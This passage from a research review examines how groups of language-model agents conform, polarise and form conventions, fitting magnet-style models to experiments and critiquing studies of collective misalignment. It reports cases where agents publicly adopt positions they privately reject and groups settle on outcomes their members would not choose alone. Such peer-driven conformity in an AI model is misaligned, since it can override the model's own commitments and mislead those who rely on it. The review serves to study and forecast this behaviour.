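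The agents in the experiment have no memory, but each one reads a list of the choices the others have already made. An agent that follows the list helps preserve it for the next reader. The group's past choices therefore keep influencing new ones even though no agent remembers them, much as a custom can outlast everyone who knows how it began.

Delay might explain part of the difference between the two directions. At most stages, the researchers let the group settle for 50 steps and then took measurements over another 25. If a step means an update by one agent, as it does elsewhere in the study, each stage lasted only about one and a half rounds. But delay can't easily explain the whole effect, because in a separate experiment with the gender pair, the group kept its new opinion after the fixed agents were gone.

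The same mathematics applies to recovery. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, about six agents with a fixed preference for A would bring a stuck group of 50 back to A, and the group would then stay there without them.

### Were the members aligned to begin with?

The study describes its agents as individually aligned and says they stay aligned when questioned alone. It reports no test of this, and the bias h can't substitute for a test because the researchers estimated h from answers to the group prompt.

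Other studies have measured or set each agent's own position separately from the group's. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) recorded agents' preferences between words before they interacted, using four models, eleven pairs of words and groups of 24. Some groups agreed on the word their members had initially liked less. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private beliefs and let them talk, with 80 percent of the group privately opposed to the position under discussion. Most of the dissenters running on DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi publicly went along with the group, even when the prompt neither described the others as supportive nor asked them to fit in. These results make it much more plausible that a group can settle on something its members would reject alone.

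An agent that answers consistently on its own may still be easily swayed by its peers. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify short texts, then showed them one peer's opposing answer and explanation (*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*). Gemma 3 27B almost always repeated its own label when working alone, yet it was the most easily swayed of the four largest models on all three tasks. The main example in the conformity study may therefore come from a model that is unusually easy to sway.

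The choice of opinions is a bigger problem for the safety claim. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and to tell the truth, but not to prefer cats to dogs. Most of the 100 pairs concern politics, including "liberal" and "conservative", where a developer may want the model to take no side. None involves a request for help with a harmful task. Some pairs are also near duplicates, with the right to die appearing twice and abortion three times, so a percentage of the list isn't a percentage of the moral questions that agents might face. The results show that a majority can override a model's lean, but the experiments did not test whether it can override a refusal to do harm.

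Agents seem considerably harder for a majority to sway when a question has a correct answer. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing unanimous support for B would choose B about 97 percent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on questions with correct answers, showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time, but only 6.7 percent when they reasoned step by step first. Reasoning might therefore lower the majority force enough for some groups to leave a position their members lean against, although Soffer and colleagues measured single answers and did not let groups keep updating. Models conformed more often, 17.4 percent of the time, when they knew that they and the majority were all AI assistants. The prompt in the conformity study also described the others as AI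 agents, which may have raised β somewhat.

Whether each agent can see the whole group also matters. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced language-model agents with low-compute statistical copies in eight published simulations, including De Marzo and colleagues' letter game. Itkin argues that an average can represent the group when every agent responds to the same overall figure, and that the error then shrinks as the group grows. When agents see only their neighbours, the error may persist or increase. The conformity study therefore tested its theory under the most favourable conditions, and few working teams of agents would show every member everyone else's opinion.

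De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed three small models on a grid where each agent saw four neighbours and chose "yes" or "no". Shared bias influenced the agents far more than their neighbours did. At the lowest temperature, the fitted curve for Llama 3.1 8B implies that an agent would say "yes" about 94 percent of the time even if all four neighbours said "no". In the notation used here, β is about 1.4 and h is about 2, far above the boundary of h = 0.11 for that β. But De Marzo and colleagues had avoided the labels "yes" and "no" because models prefer "yes" so strongly. Llama 3.1 8B also returned to its preferred side in the conformity study's gender example, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to.

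De Nobili points out that when copies of one model agree because they share a bias, their agreement is no better evidence than asking a single copy many times. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, ran simulations based on eight small models that revised their confidence in factual claims after hearing from a peer. The groups drifted toward each model's own bias wherever they started, and groups based on four of the models became confident in false claims. Those groups went wrong by following their members' lean, so they would not count as collectively misaligned under the conformity study's definition.

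Agents outside the laboratory may not produce the S-shaped curve. In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test began leaving messages for one another on a small public wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that an agent's chance of using a given wording rose almost in proportion to that wording's share of the page. The slopes ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, and a slope below 1 corresponds to a majority force below 1. A group that responds this way has only one resting point, so it can't stay stuck against its members' lean. But it may take a long time to return to that point, because nearly proportional copying erases an early majority very slowly.

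## Can the behaviour of a group of AI agents be predicted?

The agents in the conformity experiments read only a list of everyone's opinions, whereas agents in a working team usually hear from just a few others, who differ in expertise and give reasons. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tried to predict the behaviour of groups more like such teams. They recorded 9,600 groups of 32 agents, with each group discussing one question for eight rounds, and fitted a version of the magnet model to the records. Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, review other versions of the model for financial markets, segregation and the evolution of language.

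### The experiment

Each group ran on one of four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the agents 40 competition maths problems, each with two possible answers, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Every agent also received the worked solution to a different problem, as a stand-in for its own expertise. The other 20 questions were political statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society". For these, each agent played a person from a survey, for example a very liberal man in the western United States who lives alone and worries a lot.

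A network determined who heard from whom. On the random networks, an agent had three or four neighbours on average, and each tie was either friendly or unfriendly. The prompt grouped incoming messages by whether the agent tends to agree or disagree with their source. In each round, an agent read the latest messages, voted, and wrote two sentences giving its position and main reason. It voted five times to reduce the effect of chance, and the majority vote counted as its position. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds.

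The study describes snap judgements on contested questions, which limits how far its results generalise. The researchers kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most, because there is nothing to predict when a group is certain from the start. They also told the agents to answer the mathematics problems intuitively, without working them out.

### Energy and the update rule

The model gives every possible arrangement of opinions an energy, a number that measures how much social and personal pressure is left in the group:

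E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ g_i s_i

Here s_i is the position of agent i, +1 for option A and −1 for option B. The first sum includes each pair of agents once. J_ij is +1 if agents i and j have a friendly tie, −1 if they have an unfriendly one, and 0 if they don't communicate. A friendly pair therefore lowers the energy by 1 if the two agents agree and raises it by 1 if they disagree. The reverse is true for an unfriendly pair. In the second sum, g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question, which depends on its persona. An agent that leans towards A has a positive g_i and lowers the energy by choosing A.

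The agents don't calculate any of this. The model only assumes that they follow the logit rule, so that an agent usually picks the option with the lower energy, given where its neighbours stand. With constant factors absorbed into β and g_i, the rule is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β Σ J_ij s_j + g_i

The sum now runs over the agent's neighbours. A friend on A adds 1 and a friend on B subtracts 1, while unfriendly neighbours have the opposite effect. If all the agents were friends with each other and had the same leaning, the formula would reduce to the one from the conformity experiments.

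The predictions come entirely from the update rule, which could be accurate even if the agents had no energy. An energy requires that agents influence each other equally, and the fit assumes this without testing it. Physicists would also look for detailed balance, which holds if every change happens as often as its reverse in the long run. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports this property in the transitions of language-model agents. But De Nobili found that results differed between grids with even and odd side lengths, and took this as a sign that the agents on those grids were out of balance.

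Simultaneous updating can also make agents oscillate. If two friends disagree and each adopts the other's position, they still disagree, so the energy hasn't fallen and they may swap back in the next round. In most settings, agents that never switched were the most common type, followed by those that switched more than twice. Some of the latter may have been oscillating only because all the agents updated at once.

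### Why one coupling had to become three

A coupling is a number for how strongly one agent's position affects another's. Reading a message tended to draw agents towards its position, even when the prompt had labelled the sender as someone they tend to disagree with. The single coupling β doesn't fit this behaviour, because it makes an unfriendly neighbour push exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls. El and colleagues therefore used three couplings: β₀ for any neighbour, β⁺ for the extra pull of a friendly one, and β⁻ for the push of an unfriendly one. A friendly neighbour then has a total weight of β₀ + β⁺, and an unfriendly one β₀ − β⁻.

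The following numbers are invented. An agent leans slightly towards B, with g = −0.4. It has one friendly neighbour and two unfriendly ones, and all three are on A. The couplings are β⁺ = 1, β⁻ = 0.5 and β₀ = 0.8.

| Influence | Calculation | Contribution to x |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly neighbour | 1 × 1 | +1.0 |
| Unfriendly neighbours | 0.5 × (−2) | −1.0 |
| All neighbours | 0.8 × 3 | +2.4 |
| Own leaning | | −0.4 |
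| Total | | +2.0 |

The agent chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88 percent. With a single coupling of 1, the friend would add 1, the two unfriendly neighbours would subtract 2, and x would be −1.4. The predicted probability of A would then be only 20 percent, even though everyone the agent hears from supports A.

Only the two total weights affect the predictions, so the third coupling adds no flexibility. The researchers kept it to make comparison with the one-coupling model easier. Across the four language models and both types of question, a friendly neighbour's weight was between 0.99 and 3.03. An unfriendly neighbour's weight was never more than 0.73, and in six of the eight cases it was still a pull. It was a clear push only for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, at −0.47, where a friendly neighbour's pull was about six times as strong.

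### How accurate are the predictions?

The researchers fitted the rule to half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and compared it with simpler rules. The persistence rule predicts that nobody changes position. The interaction-free rule uses only personas and questions. The mean-field rule also uses the group's average opinion, but not the network.

Plain accuracy would make persistence look better than it is. If 90 of 100 agents keep their position from one round to the next, persistence, which never predicts a change, is right 90 percent of the time but misses all ten agents that switch. Balanced accuracy prevents this by averaging the accuracy across four groups: agents that stayed on A, stayed on B, switched to A and switched to B. Persistence scores 100 percent in the first two groups and zero in the other two, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. A rule that always predicts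 A also scores 50 percent.

The three-coupling rule predicted one round ahead with a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86 percent, well above every simpler rule. The single-coupling rule's balanced accuracy was close to 50 percent for some models, so for those models most of the improvement came from separating friendly and unfriendly weights.

Predicting a whole run is harder, because the rule starts from the agents' actual first answers and then bases each prediction on its previous one. Over whole runs, it scored 61 to 77 percent. Persistence does better here, often scoring 55 to 65 percent, because it predicts the starting position in every round and is right whenever an agent switches back to it. The table gives balanced accuracy over whole runs, on questions and random networks that the researchers had not used for fitting.

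| Questions and model | Persistence | Mean-field | Three couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Politics, Llama 3.1 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
| Politics, Qwen3.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Politics, Gemma 3n | 59.3 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 55.0 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 | 53.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3n | 62.2 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
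| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The three-coupling rule does best in every row, but in three of the eight it beats the mean-field rule by a point or less. The small margin makes sense for Gemma on mathematics, because its agents distinguished the least between friendly and unfriendly neighbours. The network matters much more for GPT-4o-mini, whose agents distinguished the most.

If the aim is to predict as many positions as possible, rather than to catch changes, a cruder rule sometimes does better than the three-coupling rule. Over whole runs for Qwen on politics, persistence was right 74.8 percent of the time and the three-coupling rule 71.9 percent. For Llama on politics, always guessing the more common answer was right 87.4 percent of the time, against 80.8 percent for the three-coupling rule. A continuous-time version of the rule, which allows for agents that don't reconsider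 in every round, reached 88.0 percent. When GPT-4o-mini agents updated one at a time at random moments, the continuous-time version correctly predicted 78.5 percent of positions on political questions, and persistence 76.9 percent.

### New networks and newer models

The rule also worked well on networks unlike those used to fit it. El and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on square grids, triangular grids and a family of networks with a simpler mathematical structure than random ones. Balanced accuracy was 85 to 98 percent one round ahead and 60 to 89 percent over whole runs. The grids are a limited test of the rule because all their ties are friendly. The single-coupling rule did nearly as well on them, and slightly better on one measure.

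A last experiment used larger groups and newer models, with 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both halves had the same 32 personas. When predicting one round ahead, the three-coupling rule scored 81.9 percent on politics and 80.0 percent on mathematics. Over whole runs it scored 70.4 and 67.4 percent, but the mean-field rule did better on mathematics, with 70.9 percent. The researchers had fitted the couplings anew for this group and tested them on the same network. The experiment therefore shows that a rule of this form also describes a mixed group of stronger models, but not that couplings measured on one model can be used to predict how another behaves. A developer who switches to a new model would have to watch it interact before predicting its behaviour.

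### What the groups did

Agents became more certain as they talked. The researchers measured each agent's conviction by averaging its five votes, each counted as +1 or −1, and squaring the result. A three-to-two vote gives a conviction of 0.04, and a unanimous vote gives 1. Average conviction rose for every model on both types of question.

The paper also describes the groups as starting out indifferent and ending in consensus or polarisation. This claim is less well supported, because the thresholds are set so that about a third of all observations count as indifferent. For GPT-4o-mini on politics, the threshold is a conviction of 0.96, so a group in which 29 of the 32 agents voted unanimously and the other three voted four to one would count as indifferent.

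To explain the rise in conviction, the researchers added noise to the fitted rule and simulated it for 500 rounds at 41 noise levels. In every case, the fitted rule's own noise level was below the one that corresponds to a magnet's critical temperature, so a group doesn't stay undecided. Repulsion between unfriendly neighbours can keep two hostile camps apart only if it is about as strong as the attraction between friendly ones, and it was much too weak. Groups therefore tended towards consensus, though agents whose own leanings are strongly opposed could still sustain a split.

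On mathematics, with all four models, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. The improvement was strong for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen. Llama groups also drifted towards one of the two answer labels, regardless of which answer it stood for.

El and colleagues attribute the improvement to correct neighbours, which influence an agent more than incorrect ones do. For GPT-4o-mini, a friendly neighbour had a weight of 3.22 when it was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. But with only two options, this is mathematically the same as giving every friendly neighbour a weight of about 3.07 and adding a constant push of about 0.16 towards the correct answer for each friendly tie, so the fit can't distinguish between the two explanations. The push might arise because agents find the right answer more plausible once they have any arguments to think about, whoever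 sent them. The rule can hardly account for such a tendency in any other way, because it estimates an agent's own leaning from a coarse numerical summary of the question and the persona.

Extra thinking could also have produced the gain. The agents voted without reasoning first, but between votes they wrote and read short arguments, and language models often do better when they generate more text before answering. A lone agent that read its own previous message in each round might also have improved. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from talking to other agents.

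On political statements, groups moved from left to right more often than from right to left. The researchers used 12 statements for this analysis. Agreeing was the left-leaning answer to six and the right-leaning answer to the other six, so a habit of agreeing could not produce the drift.

| Model | Groups on the right at the start | At the end | Moved left to right | Moved right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
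| Gemma 3n | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | just under 53% | 13% | 15% |

GPT-4o-mini groups started mostly on the left and still moved right, so a group's first answers don't show which way it will drift. But the finding is based on only 12 statements and 32 personas, and other personas might drift differently. The agents were also playing particular people, so the drift doesn't measure the models' own politics.

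### Identical groups can end differently

The researchers ran every group four times with the same personas, question and network. The four runs often ended differently, for example with a lasting majority in one and an even split in another. Since only chance differed between them, no rule based only on the set-up could have predicted all four. Knowing the agents' first answers helps, but chance also affects every later round.

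The fitted rule is better at predicting the mix of outcomes across groups. The researchers simulated the rule with its own randomness and compared the shares of groups that kept, lost or reversed their majority, among other outcomes, with the real shares. The average difference was about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and the largest was about 10. The simulated agents changed their answers too often, but these errors mostly cancelled out at the group level. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate how many of a thousand teams will reverse their first majority, but not which ones.

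Chance matters less in large groups. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents talk in pairs and settle on a name for something, either "Dog" or "Cat". In groups of 8, the winner varied from run to run. In groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently because of a weak bias that chance had mostly hidden in the small groups. An undecided agent still has to say one word, and its listener treats that word as evidence. These chance choices can sway a small group, but they largely cancel out in a large one. According to Tanaka's theory, the influence of a bias relative to chance grows in proportion to the size of the group and to how much information each message carries. It shrinks if agents change their beliefs more in response to each message.

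*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* also reports that groups above a critical size follow a deterministic prediction. Most teams that companies run today have far fewer than 800 agents, so the behaviour of any one team may be harder to predict than that of the large populations that many people worry about more.

### Why talk corrects some majorities and entrenches others

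El and colleagues found that groups often abandon a wrong majority, while *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found that groups can get stuck on the side they lean against. The same rule can produce both results. In the earlier example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the dividing line is about 40 percent of agents on A. If A is the correct answer, then in a large group a wrong majority of 55 percent will disappear and one of 65 percent will grow.

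The conformity experiments started some groups with as many as 95 percent of the agents assigned to the side they leaned against. The mathematics groups started with their members' own answers, on questions chosen because those answers varied, so an overwhelming wrong majority was less likely. When the conformity experiments started from an even split, their groups also went to the side they leaned towards, which on a mathematics question is more often the correct one.

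The content of the messages probably matters too. Agents that read each other's reasons can notice bad ones, while agents that see only 45 votes for B and four for A can only count them. A correct argument may also be easier to accept than an incorrect one. The mathematics agents heard from three or four neighbours instead of 49, so a local cluster of correct agents could keep its answer even when the rest of the group disagreed. Nobody has separated these explanations. Doing so would require one version of the mathematics experiment in which agents exchange votes without reasons, and another in which 90 percent of them start with the wrong answer.

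A group won't necessarily find the correct answer even when there is one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asked groups of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents to choose the better of two responses, one written by each model, and scored their choices against human judgements. At low sampling temperatures, where the models' answers vary little, the agents' initial preference for their own model's writing became a consensus within one or two rounds, and their accuracy fell. Similarly, in the political drift, the agents gave reasons for their views, but the groups still moved steadily in one direction on questions where neither side was the correct answer.

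### Rival forecasts

Okawa's model is also derived from the model of a magnet. It separates two leanings that the three-coupling rule combines, one towards the correct answer and one towards particular options, such as American shares in an investment portfolio. This distinction is useful because the first leaning makes consensus more trustworthy and the second makes it less so. However, the controlled experiments tested only the second, because they used only questions without correct answers.

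An older family of models describes opinion change as averaging. In the DeGroot model, each agent moves to an average of its neighbours' opinions, so a connected group normally ends in agreement. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also pulls each agent back toward its first opinion. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents did not reach the agreement that DeGroot predicts, and others in which their opinions changed more sharply than Friedkin-Johnsen allows. An S-shaped response to neighbours' opinions can produce both lasting splits and sudden changes.

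Averaging models can still be good enough for some forecasts. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to a discussion up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. The predictions were less accurate than a fit to the whole discussion, because errors built up from round to round. Predicting these last three rounds is easier than predicting eight rounds from the first answers, because the forecaster has already seen most of the discussion.

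For someone designing a team, the most useful forecast would predict the effect of changing the team. Okawa tested one such forecast by measuring the conformity and bias of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents in groups of three identical agents, then using those measurements to predict the behaviour of groups that mixed the models. The predictions closely matched the mixed groups' behaviour, including their weaker consensus. Agents with different response curves reach their tipping points at different levels of support, so the group changes more gradually. El and colleagues have not yet tested their own rule this way, but they propose deliberately altering ties, messages and first opinions to see whether the fitted couplings predict the effect.

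## Can a group develop norms and biases that none of its members had?

In the conformity experiments, agents saw everyone's opinions and usually leaned towards one opinion. But many human conventions, such as driving on the left, began among people who hardly cared which option was chosen and dealt with only a few others at a time. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can establish a convention this way, and whether some conventions emerge more often than expected by chance.

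### The naming game

Researchers have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how a population comes to share a word. In this version, a program draws two agents at random, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what the other chose and adds the game to its memory, which holds its last five games. The program then draws another pair.

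The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group, so agents have a reason to match their partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group. The names are single letters, and the program shuffles their order each time.

The main experiments used groups of 24 agents choosing from a list of ten letters, with each group running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. Groups settled on a single letter with all four models, and did so within 15 rounds with all but the oldest, Llama 2. If a round has as many pairings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 30 games per agent. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

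### A run worked by hand

A group of four agents with two names, Q and M, is small enough to follow. Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after each possible history of one game and after the likeliest histories of two. With an empty memory, it picks either name about half the time. After a match it repeats the name 99 percent of the time, and after a mismatch it switches to its partner's name 97 percent of the time. One possible run is:

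| Game | Players | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1 and 2 | M, M | Match |
| 2 | Agents 3 and 4 | Q, M | Mismatch |
| 3 | Agents 3 and 4 | M, Q | Mismatch |
| 4 | Agents 1 and 3 | M, M | Match |
| 5 | Agents 2 and 4 | M, M | Match |

The match in game 1 is luck. After game 2, agents 3 and 4 both switch, so they fail again, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If agents always switched names after a failure, the number of agents using M would never change and the group could never agree.

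But after two failures, the agents become less predictable. Agent 3, which has just tried M, tries it again 55 percent of the time. Agent 4, whose partner has just tried M, adopts it 85 percent of the time. Agents 1 and 2 have seen only M and almost always repeat it. The chance that games 4 and 5 both produce a match on M is therefore about 46 percent. If both do, all four agents have just succeeded with M and will very probably use it again. The lucky match in game 1 mattered because it left two agents that kept offering M while the others were undecided.

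If agents 1 and 2 had matched on Q instead, and games 2 and 3 had gone as before, the chance of games 4 and 5 both producing a match on Q would be only about 7 percent. An early match on M is almost seven times as likely to spread in this run, even though neither name earns a higher reward and the agents had no measurable preference at the start.

### A bias that appears by the third game

The difference comes from the way the model responds to failure. After two mismatches in a row, an agent whose latest partner chose M adopts M 85 percent of the time, but one whose latest partner chose Q adopts Q only 45 percent of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the share of agents choosing M is 50.8 percent in the first game and 48.7 percent in the second, both statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3 percent in the third. From then on, agents more often meet partners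 who choose M, succeed with it themselves and so repeat it.

Ashery and colleagues compared the first choices of lone agents with the conventions that 40 groups per model reached:

| Model | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

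The evidence for a collective bias is very strong for the Llama models. It is weak for Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8 percent of the time. The effect also depends on which names the groups choose between. Llama 3 groups choosing between X and Y always settled on X, but those choosing between F and J settled on F in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

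The bias doesn't seem to require fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. A version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been fine-tuned had no initial preference between two random strings of characters, but by the second game it chose one of them 63 percent of the time.

### How many dissenters overturn a convention?

Once a group has a convention, its agents keep succeeding with it and have little reason to change. To see how firmly they hold it, the researchers filled every agent's memory with one name and then added committed agents that always chose the other. The supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* gives the smallest number that brought the whole group over:

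| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that start with Q as their convention abandon it even without any committed agents. Claude groups are equally hard to move in either direction, which fits their weak collective bias. Experiments with people have found that a committed minority of about 25 percent can overturn a convention, and theoretical models predict thresholds between 10 and 40 percent.

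These thresholds are rough. For three of the models, a minority had to convert the group within 30 rounds to count as large enough, so a smaller one might succeed given more time. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs per setting, with agents that remembered only three games. Still, the same group can be very easy or very hard to move depending on which name it already uses, so a developer can't describe a model's resistance to infiltration with a single number.

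### What group size does

Baronchelli's team extended the experiment in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, where some groups agreed on the word their members had initially liked less. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London. Querying a language model for every move would have been far too expensive, but with two words and a memory of five games, an agent has only 1,365 possible histories. The researchers measured the model's probability of choosing each word after each history and stored the results in a table, which simulated agents then used to choose their words.

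The simulated groups closely matched groups of real language-model agents in three test cases. A separate check compared the table with the model's actual answers for 64 histories. They differed significantly for four histories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences.

The words came in socially loaded pairs, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction amplified some initial preferences, reversed others and created preferences where agents had none. The direction of these shifts depended on the model. Agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those running GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

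As in Tanaka's experiment, larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet they settled on "African" 60 percent of the time in groups of three, 72 percent in groups of ten, 98 percent in groups of 100, and practically always in groups of 1,000. Depending on the model and the words, the group size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Size can even change which word usually wins, so a developer who tests only small groups may expect the wrong result in larger ones. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups of up to five usually settled on "straight", but groups of six or more settled on "gay" more often than not.

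The theory behind these results describes a population so large that chance cancels out. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, meaning that it contains a particular history. This share changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after playing an agent with history j. The first term counts the agents that leave state k because they play another game, and the double sum counts those that arrive. Every P_k(i, j) comes directly from the table of measured choices. Since all agents start with empty memories, the equation gives one path and one outcome for each model and pair of words.

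The equation usually has two resting points, one for each word, where every memory contains only that word. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both points are stable or only the one for the word that usually wins is. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* finds that both are stable for all eleven word pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large group of these agents would therefore always reach the same convention from a fresh start, but would keep the other convention if it had already adopted it. With Llama 3.1, neither point is stable for "less" and "more", and large groups never agree.

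The words are only labels for moves in a points game, so a group that settles on "gay" has not expressed a view about anyone. The researchers distinguish this kind of misalignment from a departure from human values. They tested a version in which agents briefly explained their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members had lacked, and these were stronger in larger groups, but nobody has yet shown a reversal in that version.

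### Was the bias in the model all along?

Slight biases in the individual agents don't seem to fully explain the groups' biases. A group could magnify a preference too small to show up in a test of the model's first choices, since in the simplest mathematical version of the naming game even a small fixed bias reliably decides the winner. But Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time on their own, and all 40 of their groups settled on M. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" is even clearer evidence, because magnifying a preference can't reverse it.

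A better version of the objection is that the bias lies in how the model responds to past games. The table of measured choices strongly supports this, because the researchers filled it in by questioning one agent at a time, and it was enough to reproduce what real groups did. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the tables to simulate groups in which agents meet only certain others. A single Llama 3.1 agent has the uneven response to failure that favours M, and anyone could find it by showing that agent the right histories.

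A tester can't predict which option the group will settle on from the uneven response alone. The average response over the four possible one-game histories slightly favours Q, yet the groups settle on M. The correct prediction depends on how often each history comes up, which in turn depends on what the other agents do. So although the members already had the tendencies that produce the bias, the tester still has to simulate the group, or solve its equation, to predict the outcome.

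For a simple game, a developer could look for such tendencies by showing one agent many invented histories, then swapping the names in each history and checking whether the agent's answers swap too. With two names, there are 1,024 possible histories of five games. With ten names, there are ten billion, so running the group would take less computation than testing every history.

Whether the bias counts as emergent depends on the definition. Baronchelli's team calls a pattern emergent when local interactions alone produce coordination across a whole population, without a central authority. The conventions meet this definition, even if someone could have predicted them from the table. If an emergent property must instead be one that the parts lack, a shared convention still qualifies, because a single agent can't have one. Under this second definition, the bias towards M qualifies only if "bias"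 means a preference in the first choice. If "bias" also includes uneven reactions to experience, each agent already had it.

### Did the agents already know the game?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised a different doubt, that the agents may be reproducing published results because research on coordination games is probably in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that the game would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the experiment's code narrows an agent's list of words to the one that last produced a match, which would make agreement trivial.

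The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, every model said one opponent. Keeping the first name that works makes sense in a two-player game, but agents in a population that did so rigidly would get stuck, because different pairs start with different names. Recognising the game also doesn't determine whether an agent should choose Q or M. Llama 3.1 groups even abandon Q when everyone is succeeding with it, the opposite of the textbook strategy.

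The reply is convincing about the collective bias. As for the code, the later simulations never remove a word from an agent's options, and nearly all groups still agree. But the reply doesn't explain why the models respond unevenly to Q and M, and the cause may well be their training data.

The leakage problem is most serious for researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people, since a model trained on texts about human conventions is poor evidence of how those conventions arise. Barrie and Törnberg point out a similar problem with human subjects: economics students reach the predicted outcome in coordination games more often than others do. Leakage matters much less to someone who wants to know what groups of AI agents will do, because models in everyday use were trained on the same literature, and the conventions they adopt because of it still count as conventions.

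### A ranking among equals

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) reports exploratory experiments on whether agents in equal positions form a hierarchy. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square of a picture that all of them could see, and nobody told them what to draw. Without other constraints, they produced elaborate, separate drawings and paid little attention to one another. When Auber limited the number of words they could use to describe the picture, and told them to imitate a neighbour if they couldn't describe it within the limit, the drawings began to converge.

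In the last phase, agents also tried to predict how the picture would change. Another instance of the same language model scored their predictions, and the program showed all the agents the ranking. Some agents took the lead and others copied them, until a new pattern appeared elsewhere in the picture and the ranking changed. Auber concludes that such inequality may be unavoidable among agents that predict and imitate one another.

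The evidence for this is very weak. The sessions had nine to 25 agents and lasted about an hour, and Auber gives no measure of how unequal the attention was. The agents also saw who ranked highest, and the system let them preferentially follow the best predictors, so high-ranked agents were likely to attract followers anyway. Auber responds that some agents were already attracting more imitators in the word-limit phase, before any ranking existed. But that phase included an instruction to imitate, and even random copying would leave some agents with more imitators than others. Auber also did not control for an agent's position in the picture or in the prompt.

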